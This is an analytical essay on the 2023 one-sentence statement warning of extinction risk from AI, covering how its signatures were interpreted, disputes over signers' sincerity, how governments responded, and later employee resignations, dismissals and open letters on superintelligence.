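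It is hard to know how many other signatories made the same mistake. Schneier had a popular blog and a reputation for careful judgments about risk, so he had the means and a reason to correct the record. A little-known lecturer who had misread the sentence might have kept quiet.

His correction could not undo the effect of his signature either. It was common knowledge that respected people had signed a warning about extinction, but far fewer people knew that one of them didn't believe it.

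Schneier misread the statement in good faith, but he came to think that public statements about AI hid much larger differences. In October 2023, he wrote in *AI Risks* that "deeply divided factions" were behind almost all of them, including people worried about the far future, people alarmed by present-day chatbots and deepfakes, and people interested in business revenue. He had ended his June post by saying that he should learn not to sign group statements.

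### Competing guesses about the signatories

Schneier also recommended the sociologist Kieran Healy's comments on the statement and quoted, with approval, a critique by a philosopher and two computer scientists. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat and that the pandemic was not over, and they questioned whether extinction from AI was equally pressing.

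Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Researchers, they argued, should call for those systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. But Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. In that case, it would make more sense to start with harms that AI was already causing, such as growing inequality. They doubted that a society that neglected those harms would handle future ones any better.

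They also read "risk from AI" as suggesting a machine acting on its own, and argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI would become dangerous much sooner. Someone who signed because they were worried about terrorists using AI would have agreed with them on that point.

Soroush Pour, a technologist on a sabbatical to study the risk, published a reply two days later. He argued that extinction matters more than inequality because people can recover from inequality. He added that extinction could be an urgent problem even if it was decades away, because the problem might take decades to solve. He denied that the signatories thought it remote, citing predictions of human-level AI by Demis Hassabis (within a decade), Geoffrey Hinton (within 20 years) and Sam Altman (in the first half of the century).

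Pour thought that asking the companies to shut down ignored the competition between them. If the more careful companies stopped, a less careful one would take the lead, so governments would have to coordinate, as they had on nuclear energy. This is a good reason for one company not to stop alone, but a chief executive who believed it could still have called publicly for all of them to stop together. He could sign the statement without saying whether he wanted that.

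Neither side could show what most signatories believed. Lazar and colleagues gave their impression, and Pour cited three of the most famous names on a list of more than 350. They could argue about what signatories believed only because the sentence the Center had asked people to endorse gave no date.

Lajoie and Sridhar, colleagues of Yoshua Bengio at Mila, his AI institute in Montreal, argued in the magazine Noema against making extinction the focus. A person can take the risk seriously and still not think it should be a global priority, so a missing signature was not good evidence of indifference.

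### Names without reasons

Andrew Ng, whose online courses introduced many people to machine learning, was puzzled by the list of signatories because he respected people on it. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He expected it to do far more good than harm, for example by improving healthcare and making cars safer. He also worried that regulators might spend time on remote dangers, such as AI launching nuclear weapons by itself, instead of passing privacy or competition laws that technology companies would dislike.

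Ng cited Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, who thought that a large, quiet majority of the field was building useful software and did not share the safety campaigners' fears. Dan Hendrycks had said the opposite, that many people in the field were quietly worried. We cannot tell from a list of signatories which of them was right, because neither quiet group is on it. The surveys suggest that they may both have been partly right, since many of the worried respondents also expected AI to do good overall and would hardly have identified with the campaigners.

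The signatures did have some effect on Ng, a prominent sceptic. He said that his high regard for some of the people who were worried made him feel an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and he began looking for people who could explain how extinction might happen. The Center had hoped to "open up discussion", and Ng was now seeking one. He had to ask for explanations because the statement listed people he trusted but didn't include their reasons.

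Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI who knew many of the signatories and thought they meant well, objected in Freethink mainly that they had provided no scenario for extinction. This, he wrote, left the public with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it. He looked for a scenario on the Center for AI Safety's website, which listed eight kinds of risk. Only the use of AI to make weapons seemed to him to lead anywhere near extinction, and the main example there was chemical weapons, which governments have already banned.

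Defenders replied, as Hendrycks had, that the Center would have gotten fewer signatures for a more detailed statement. The *Columbia Journalism Review* wrote that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like.

That explains well why the Center left the scenarios out, but it does not give Cristianini what he wanted. Readers can judge an argument without caring much who signed it, but a text with no argument leaves them only the names to go on. A short statement therefore makes readers rely more on the signatures, even though each signature is weaker evidence.

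### Why the heads of AI companies signed

Signatures are especially hard to interpret when the signers might profit from them. Dylan Baker, the researcher who thought the statement distracted people from present harms, also called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science, and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that talk of an apocalypse suited Altman's marketing strategy because it made the product seem very powerful.

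The other charge concerned regulation. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that social media companies had asked for rules and then got a say when legislators wrote them. Strict rules can also help large companies by keeping out smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. Lazar and colleagues warned against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

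Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought that most signatories were sincere but that the warning served the industry anyway. He argued in Undark that warning about a hypothetical disaster costs a company much less than fixing biased systems or compensating people who lose their jobs. He noted that Altman had threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome.

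Several people have disputed the claim that the statement was a corporate stunt. Pour found it absurd that a chief executive would advertise a product by saying it could wipe out humanity. David Krueger told Canadian politicians, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that the claim was "demonstrably false" because researchers had held these concerns for decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He accepted that company heads might sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote their products, but thought they were also scared and wanted someone to stop the race. Others pointed out that most of the signatories were academics with no company to promote. One critic answered that a professor could also benefit, by signing a warning about the distant future and then changing nothing about his own work.

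The journalist Garrison Lovely tried to test the charge of hype in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. He reasoned that if fear of extinction were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been spreading it. But Elon Musk was the only one who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which had probably gained more from the AI boom than any other company, had compared the technology to a microwave oven.

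Lovely's evidence counts against a conspiracy among big technology companies. It is less useful for judging Altman, because OpenAI in its early years needed to attract investors and engineers in a way that Microsoft did not. In 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think people would go extinct, and he did not mention the possibility in an essay the following September. Lovely thought the pressures of running a growing company had changed what Altman emphasised. One reader replied that Altman's record would also fit someone who had used the risk to raise money and stopped mentioning it when it became inconvenient, and Lovely largely accepted the point.

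Bayes' rule helps explain why the signature alone is not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. The numbers in this example are also invented. Suppose a reader thinks a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If 90% of sincere executives and 80% of cynical ones would sign the sentence, his signature raises the probability that he is sincere only from 50% to 53%. A pledge to stop training larger models if his rivals did the same would be far more informative, because his company could lose its lead if he kept it. If 40% of sincere executives and 5% of cynical ones would make that pledge, it would raise the probability to 89%.

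Cynical executives might also have avoided signing if they thought it would make regulation more likely. If this left only 40% of them willing to sign, a signature would raise the probability that an executive was sincere to 69%. But the statement does not mention regulation, and Altman had already publicly supported licences for the most advanced models, as Roose reported at the time. A cynical executive who expected to help write the rules might have been keener to sign. Google and OpenAI opposed a specific AI safety bill in California's legislature in 2024, according to Lovely. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with a desire for regulation of any kind, but a company that wanted only friendly rules would also have opposed the bill, as would one that was worried about AI but thought the bill was badly written.

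Signing the statement may have harmed the signatories more than it first appeared. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes company founders as baffled that the public has taken their warnings at face value. But harm they did not foresee in 2023 cannot show that they were sincere when they signed.

### When readers take the sentence for a claim

In *AI #14*, his newsletter that week, Mowshowitz wrote that one could reasonably say "everyone" had signed the statement, and he praised the big news outlets for focusing on its real message, that AI poses an extinction risk. Schneier had signed the statement but denied that AI poses such a risk. The Center for AI Safety also encouraged the stronger reading. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* presented the signatories as a historic coalition that was establishing extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems.

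So signatures on the same sentence can mislead readers about whether the signers agree on a claim, though some conclusions are much safer than others. In the example, a reader who concluded from the short text that 400 researchers thought extinction a real possibility would be wrong about 100 of them, and one who concluded that the whole field thought so would be wrong about 500. A politician who read the real list could correctly conclude that many leading researchers were seriously worried, as the surveys and the signatories' interviews confirm, but not that experts agreed, since Ng and Yann LeCun disagreed.

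The signatories can be misled too. In the example, each of the 100 doubtful signers sees 399 other names beneath a warning about extinction and may well assume the rest all mean it. This is pluralistic ignorance again, with the doubters now in the position that worried researchers were in before. They might be even less likely to speak up than those researchers were, since they would have to explain why they signed.

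One reader of the announcement suggested listing the separate risks and asking the 300 or so prominent signatories to rate the probability of each. Some would have refused, and an employer might object more to a number than to a signature. But the Center could have collected the ratings privately with the signatures and published only their range beside the names. Schneier could then have signed the same sentence and put the probability of extinction at close to zero.

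## What changed after the statement was published

After the statement was published on 30 May 2023, the campaign could have led more people to sign, more people to talk about extinction in their own words, or governments to act. The evidence is best for what governments did, although the Center for AI Safety's stated aim was to make it easier for people to talk about extreme risks from AI.

### The list after launch

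A researcher who would sign only after 300 others had little way of knowing that 300 had signed until the names were published. Signatures added after publication should therefore be the most direct sign of a cascade, in which each new signature raises the total to someone else's threshold.

*Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350 the day after the release. The list grew, but the Center published only the names that met its bar and did not say when each person had signed. The list's length therefore depends partly on how strict the staff were and how quickly they checked names. Late signers may also not have been waiting for others to sign, and may simply have heard about the statement on the news.

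### Two questions at the White House

At the end of March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News read the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, a prediction by an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". She and several other people in the room chuckled, according to *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). Doocy replied, "It sounds crazy, but is it?"

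On 31 May, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, whether the council took the Center's warning seriously. He answered, "we're taking this extremely seriously", according to Rev's transcript of the briefing (2023).

This is the kind of change the Center wanted, but Doocy had quoted one man who was certain of disaster, while the second reporter cited a group of experts who thought it possible. The second reporter also got the Center's name wrong and mentioned only a dozen or so signatories. People in the briefing room heard that experts had warned of extinction, but hardly anything about who those experts were.

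The White House's message barely changed either. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, she said that to seize AI's opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks". President Biden had posted almost the same words on 4 May, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* (2023).

Biden had become more worried over the spring. In early April he said it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*). On 1 June he told a graduation ceremony that some scientists were "very worried" that AI could overtake human thinking (Washington Examiner, 2023). But he attributed this worry to eight scientists he had met in the Oval Office, not to the statement.

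### Sunak, von der Leyen and a sentence short enough to quote

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter the day it was released and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he wanted people to be reassured, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. A week later, in Washington, he repeated the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", McGrath (2023) reported in *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*.

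Extinction was already on Sunak's agenda before the statement was published. On 24 May, six days earlier, he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. It also mentions £100 million for a new taskforce on AI, so that money can't have been a response to the statement.

Sunak made more use of the statement in the autumn. On 26 October, a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, he quoted the whole sentence in a speech at the Royal Society (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen, but he argued that leaders had to act when the technology's biggest developers were warning about it. He then announced an AI Safety Institute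 to test new models.

The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had also quoted the sentence in full on 13 September, in her annual address to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", then called for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN panel that summarises climate science for governments, to assess AI's risks and benefits.

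The two leaders could quote the whole statement because it was so short. Quoting it also let them raise the possibility of extinction without saying how likely they thought it was. A politician who feared ridicule could point to the signatories, much as a nervous researcher could point to Geoffrey Hinton.

But they used the same words to support different policies. Von der Leyen urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act, the EU's proposed law on AI, as soon as possible. Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Neither misused the sentence, because the signatories had not endorsed any policy.

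Sunak also proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report. The statement may have helped him justify these projects, but it is much harder to argue that he would not have pursued them without it, since he had already discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan earlier in May.

### A cascade or a change of mind

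People might have talked more about extinction in 2023 because the list of signatories made it safer to do so, or because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March, had frightened them. If the list made it safer, public warnings should have increased while anonymously expressed concern stayed the same. If GPT-4 changed people's minds, both should have increased.

Suppose that 360 of 1,000 researchers privately worry about extinction and 18 of them say so in public. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen next.

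| | Worried in private | Speaking in public | Share of the worried who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 360 | 18 | 5% |
| After a cascade | 360 | 90 | 25% |
| After a change of mind | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| After more calls from journalists | 360 | 90 | 25% |

In anonymous surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5%. The wording of the question varied, so the comparison is rough. If GPT-4 had alarmed the whole field, the 2023 figure should have been higher.

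The median can stay the same even when many answers change, though. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave a probability of zero, and if all of them had moved to 4%, it would not have changed. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest increase in worry might not show up at all.

Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers publicly warned of extinction, or how many news stories covered the subject, in the months before and after the statement. Even with those counts, it would be hard to distinguish a cascade, in which some researchers' warnings prompted others, from an increase in press interest. Journalists who had begun writing about chatbots every week may have phoned researchers who would have said the same thing two years earlier if asked.

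A change of mind can also set off a cascade. In Kuran's model, people who become more frightened find it harder to stay silent, so some speak earlier and bring in others. An increase in both private worry and public warnings would therefore not rule out a cascade. The dates and places of the warnings would be better evidence. Warnings caused by GPT-4 should have increased from March, whereas those caused by the list of signatories should have jumped after 30 May, especially in departments where a colleague had signed.

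Hinton's case shows how the two causes can get mixed up. By his own account he changed his mind suddenly, and he had left Google and spoken to journalists weeks before the statement came out. He did not need the statement to speak out, but his name on it may have helped others who had been worried for much longer to do so.

The surveys make it unlikely that a large number of people in the field became newly afraid in 2023, but they don't show that the statement got people talking.

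### Private praise and public refusals

In 2025, two years after the statement, Nate Soares wrote that some officials had praised his case in private but declined to do so in public. This looks like preference falsification, but it is unclear whether the officials were hiding a sincere worry from voters or being polite to a visitor whose views they found eccentric.

Soares blamed some of the difficulty on the people doing the warning. He argued that when people talk about extinction as if believing in it were shameful, listeners pick up on the embarrassment and treat them accordingly. He also thought advisers got lost in their own disagreements. When an elected official asked how bad things looked, an adviser might dwell on whether the risk was 25% or 90% and never mention that he thought the whole race was reckless. The 2023 statement had allowed people with such different estimates to speak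 together, but it couldn't do much to help an adviser answering questions alone.

One reader of Soares's essay disagreed about the cause, arguing that politicians in Washington had become more receptive, and more willing to admit it, almost entirely because AI had improved. Another, a graduate in biomedicine, wrote that he had found the site through the 2023 letter on extinction, which may have been the Center's statement, and had read about the subject almost constantly since. He still found it hard to talk about without sounding condescending or crazy.

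In October 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz said that many people had "gotten worse" on AI risk since the statement and that it would be interesting to ask the signatories to reaffirm it. This would be useful because a signature only shows what someone was willing to say on one day. People rarely ask to come off a list, and even Schneier expressed his second thoughts on his blog. The list could therefore keep growing while fewer of its signatories were willing to repeat the warning.

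Refusals would be hard to interpret, however, because a chief executive who declined to sign again might have become less worried about extinction risk or begun to fear how investors would react.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives".

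Coxon also described the gap between private and public opinion that the 2023 statement was meant to close. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He said many executives and senior researchers softened their language in the press "to sound sensible", but he heard the same people express fear in private.

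Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied to that post 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

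Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected warnings from nine people who spoke up within 72 hours, including Coxon. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that trying to stop AI from killing everyone had been his job. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wasn't sure about literal extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". *The AI Apocalypse* also asked why they had taken so long.

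The posts look more like a cascade than anything in the public record from May 2023, because anyone could see who was responding to whom. Wolfe was responding to Hubinger, not directly to Coxon. In 2023, signatures were collected privately, so the public could not see any such chain.

Some of these researchers had long been worried and had presumably said so to colleagues, but the public was much less familiar with their views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described millions of people discovering that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction, although Hinton and others had been giving such estimates for years.

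The people who spoke up that week voiced both old and new fears, and at least one had recently changed his mind about how close the danger was. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, said recent progress had led him to see a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

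Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and planned a briefing for senators. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blog, he then published a plan to keep building. Critics of the 2023 statement had already complained about chief executives who endorsed the warning and carried on.

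### An expensive warning and a cheap one

Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left the company after four months, two months before the shares would have vested, and that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

Resigning to give a warning is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement. In the earlier example, signing raised the probability that a chief executive was sincere from 50% to only 53%. Suppose that one in 100 sincere researchers would resign as Coxon did, but only one in 2,000 insincere ones. His resignation would then raise the probability that he was sincere from 50% to 95%. These numbers are invented too, and a sincere person can still be wrong. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety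 to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what pressure to race might do later.

Readers learn about only one person from a resignation, though, and it may discourage colleagues who want to keep their jobs. If Coxon had to leave before he could speak, an employee might conclude that she would have to leave too. A list of signatories that includes her chief executive protects her much better.

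Hubinger's reply may therefore have mattered more to other employees than the resignation did, because he spoke out without leaving the company. When Zeteo collected the posts, his reply had been viewed about 40 million times and the post he was answering about 24 million. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, so critics suspected marketing, as they had in 2023. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he would give up his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival.

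The cost of speaking can't be the main reason so many people listened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared three resignations over safety:

| Who resigned | When | Company | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 100 million |

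Leike and Sharma also gave up their jobs. They may already have owned their shares, in which case resigning cost them less than it cost Coxon, but hardly by enough to explain a difference of this size.

Lichtenberg's explanation was mainly timing. By September, many Americans were already angry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that their electricity would become more expensive. He also described what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he was right.

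Both explanations concern the public. They explain less well why Coxon's colleagues spoke, since the colleagues already knew what they thought and had probably heard the arguments many times. Some may have been ready to speak for months. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter on the pace of development that July, and Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said a few days earlier that AI was entering a scary phase. After that, one more person speaking publicly may have been enough to prompt them.

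A collective statement that requires little of its signatories may work best when it is followed by individual statements that require more. Signing the Center's statement required little of most of the more than 350 people who did so, and few had to explain themselves. Only a handful of prominent researchers spoke up in the days after Coxon resigned, but they gave probabilities, criticised their employers' plans and, in Wolfe's case, said which part of the warning they doubted. They could not have done this by signing a shared statement.

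### The dismissals at OpenAI

A month after Coxon resigned, employees had a new reason to wonder what might happen to them if they spoke out. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had announced the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

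The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

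It is unclear from the two accounts who was right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a researcher can mishandle them while raising a legitimate concern. But other employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing who was right. If they believe OpenAI fired the three for being candid, they will want others to join them before they speak, even if that belief is mistaken.

According to OpenAI, the offence was sharing information, not having an opinion. An employee could sign the 2023 statement without that risk because it revealed nothing about her company's models, and it would have been hard to accuse her of leaking when Altman had signed it too. But outsiders need information about a particular model to know whether it is dangerous, and she would have to leave that out.

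## Later statements that changed the design

The 2023 statement contained no policy proposal, and the Center for AI Safety published the signers' names. Later organisers asked for a ban, limited signing to employees of AI companies, let people sign anonymously, or collected endorsements from organisations. The table compares the 2023 statement with three later ones.

| | 2023 statement | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier | MisAnthropic Statement |
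|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 | 28 July 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Length | 22 words | 30 words | 27-word request after about 130 words of reasons | 69 words |
| Demand | Make the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | US support for tools to slow AI development | Reject one company's "attempt to amass power" |
| Who could sign | Invited people, then anyone the Center approved | Anyone | Employees of leading AI companies | Anyone |
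| How they signed | By name, with a check by email or personal contact | Online | By name or anonymously, with proof of employment | By name, with a check by email |
| Signatures at launch | More than 350 | More than 15,000 on the first day | 1,134 | About 430 by the next evening |
| Later signatures | More, as staff approved names | About 65,000 within weeks | 1,324 after five days | More than 1,000 after six days |
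| Altman, Hassabis or Amodei | All three | None | Amodei | None |

### Asking for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and controllably. According to the preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted, superintelligence means AI that is far better than any person at almost every kind of thinking.

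The Institute also reused the Center's stated purpose from 2023, but to publicize opposition rather than worry. It wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who opposed a rush to superintelligence.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed again. Hardin's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also named five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The list had 32,214 names when Mowshowitz wrote about it and nearly 65,000 when the Institute sent its monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Their signatures were probably more informative than those on the 2023 statement, because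 they were asking for a ban on something that many leading AI companies openly hoped to build. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one.

Although the text included a demand, supporters disagreed about what they had signed. In the launch release, Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

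Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development in the Institute's poll from 100%, but people who want regulation may still want superintelligence. In the same poll, 64% wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and controllable, which is closer to what the signers had endorsed.

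### Can people agree on an aim before a method?

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any policy for carrying it out "would not feel nice to sign". He expected someone to build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the whole world coordinated to prevent it. That would require giving some global body almost unchecked power to stop everyone else, which he thought might be worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

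Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten defended the signers. He argued that a vague statement of values can be useful before anyone has a plan, because it creates common knowledge that people care, and they can then work out the details. He also questioned whether enforcement would have to look the way Ball imagined, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball partly accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery. He said he would have stayed silent if the signers had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition that it be proven safe first troubled him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the condition was there to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would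 have kept quiet about an unconditional ban.

Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour. He argued that people were right to call for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Mowshowitz was not convinced that this difference mattered, but it matters a great deal to Ball's argument. A country can protect its own children by banning child labour even if its neighbours do nothing, but a ban on superintelligence could fail everywhere if one country ignored it. Someone could therefore share the aim and reasonably refuse to sign until they had seen how it would be achieved.

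Ball's argument is weaker if there are options between a world government and a free-for-all. One participant in the exchange pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. Mowshowitz read the statement as asking only that developers make a strong case for safety before doing anything likely to produce superintelligence. He thought that such a requirement would have little effect on AI development for several years if sceptics were right that superintelligence was far off.

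A reader of his newsletter questioned the other condition, strong public support. The reader noted that people have panicked about most new technologies and asked whether any, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had such support. If none had, a conditional prohibition might never end.

Alexander and Tegmark thought that people who signed a statement of an aim remained free to reject any particular method of achieving it. Signing does not commit them to a method, but opponents can still attribute one to them, as they had done to people who merely shared the pause letter's concerns. Signers of the one-sentence statement could rebut this more easily because they had not asked anyone to stop anything.

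### A letter for employees

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signers had to prove they worked for a company that builds the most advanced models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

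The signed text included the reasons for the statement, unlike in 2023, when the Center put its reasons in a separate preamble. The signers agreed that there was a real risk of AI advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The organisers left out "extinction", the hardest word in the 2023 statement, and added a request for government action.

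The request was easier to accept than a ban because the signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that asking only for the ability was one of the organisers' best decisions, along with choosing the word "pace" over "pause" or "slowdown".

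Ball signed this letter. He said he did not know whether it would ever be necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. He had criticised the 2025 statement for naming an aim without a method, and the signers of this letter asked for help developing one. But by then he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which had endorsed the letter, so the wording may not have been his only reason for signing.

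Other signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. By 2 August the list had 1,324 signers, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

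John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the first person on the list, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the companies to start designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Schulman's reason fits the theory of assurance contracts quite well. A company that would never slow down alone might agree to do so if its rivals were bound to do the same. Before the companies can negotiate such an agreement, each needs some reason to think the others would want one. A list of senior people from rival companies provides that reason. The list is public, so each company knows the others have seen it.

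The organisers also published comments from signers who wanted to explain themselves, which the Center had not done in 2023. About 70 people had left one by the evening of the launch. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow down a "deadly race". Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, wrote separately of being "not in favor of stopping". Readers could therefore see that people with quite different views had signed the same request, whereas in 2023 they had to guess.

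### What the anonymous signatures show

On the day of the release, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 (24%) are anonymous and listed only by employer.

These 267 people agreed with the text enough to sign it, but did not want their names made public. Their choice shows that signing openly still seemed risky to some employees, even after Amodei had signed and two of the companies had supported the letter. If the organisers had required names, they would have had between 867 and 1,134 signatures, depending on how many of the 267 would have signed openly.

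The 24% is only an indirect measure of how many employees were afraid. It leaves out those who were too nervous to sign even anonymously and those who signed openly despite being afraid. It may also include people who hid their names for reasons unrelated to their employers, such as avoiding abuse from strangers, protecting a visa application or keeping their politics private. Comparing the anonymous share at companies that endorsed the letter with the share at companies that did not would give better evidence of fear of employers.

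Employees at Google and OpenAI had used anonymity a few months earlier in "We Will Not Be Divided", a February 2026 letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Anonymity probably protected those signers from more than it did the July signers, because they were telling their own managers what to do, while the July signers were asking the government for something that some of their managers also wanted.

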